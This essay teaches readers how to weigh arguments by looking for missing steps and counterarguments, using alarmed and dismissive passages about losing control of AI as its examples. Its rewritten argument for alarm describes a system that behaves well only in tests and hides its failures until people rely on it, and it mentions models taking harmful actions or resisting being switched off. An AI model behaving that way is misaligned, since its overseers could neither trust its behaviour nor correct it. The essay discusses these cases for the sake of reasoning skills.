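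Readers can correct for style by asking what step an argument leaves out. The alarmed writer doesn't say what would prevent operators from switching the system off. The dismissive writer doesn't explain why predicting words would keep a system under its operators' control, given that the words can be commands that a computer carries out.

Readers can correct for style by naming two counterarguments to each passage. Against the alarmed passage, they could argue that companies can test a model and restrict its access before training a larger one, and can use other AI systems to help monitor the model. Against the dismissive passage, they could argue that operators may discover a harmful action only after the model has taken it. They could also argue that a model can gain new abilities as it grows even if its basic method stays the same, so the method alone doesn't limit what it can do.

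**Rewriting both views.** A better reassuring argument would be that companies lose customers if their systems ignore instructions, so they have a reason to look for this fault. Early systems are too weak to do much damage when they fail, and each failure shows engineers what to fix before they build a stronger system.

A better argument for alarm would be that companies can reward a system only for behaviour they observe. A system that behaves well only in tests earns the same rewards as an obedient one, so engineers may not see any failures they could learn from until people already rely on it.

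The rewritten arguments differ on whether the failures of weaker systems reveal the faults that would matter in stronger ones, a question the reader can investigate. The original passages contained nothing she could investigate, so if she thought beforehand that there was a 20 percent chance of people losing control of AI, she should still think so after reading them.

A reader will get this result only if she treats both passages alike. Evans and colleagues suggested that people may check an argument's logic mainly when they dislike its conclusion. If so, a reader who finds AI catastrophe absurd would notice the circularity in the first passage and miss it in the second. She might do better to start with the one she agrees with, while she still has the patience to look for mistakes.

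### Lower ratings and overcorrection

Trying to answer a question about an explanation can make even a good one look worse, so readers who become less satisfied with an explanation aren't necessarily judging it more accurately. In Cruz and Lombrozo's experiment with the follow-up question, people who had read complete explanations also reported more gaps after the question, although the text had given them the answer. Their average rating of the gaps rose by 0.30 points, compared with 0.16 for people who had read circular explanations.

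Asking for the missing step is especially easy to overdo, because every explanation leaves something unexplained. Someone who learns that crushing candy produces static electricity can ask where the electricity comes from, and then ask for an explanation of that answer too. A useful limit is to ask only for steps the argument needs to reach its conclusion. A writer who claims that operators will lose control of AI has to explain what would stop the operators from switching it off, but not how computer chips work.

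A reader can also overcorrect by subtracting a fixed amount for style, because she seldom knows how much the style has influenced her. It is safer to judge the restated argument from scratch and use that judgment instead of the first one.

The procedure can't show that an argument's premises are true, and a reader who questions a false argument and finds no flaw may trust it more as a result. The improved arguments above are easier to believe than the originals, but each still rests on a premise about how future systems will behave, and the rewriting has not made that premise more likely.
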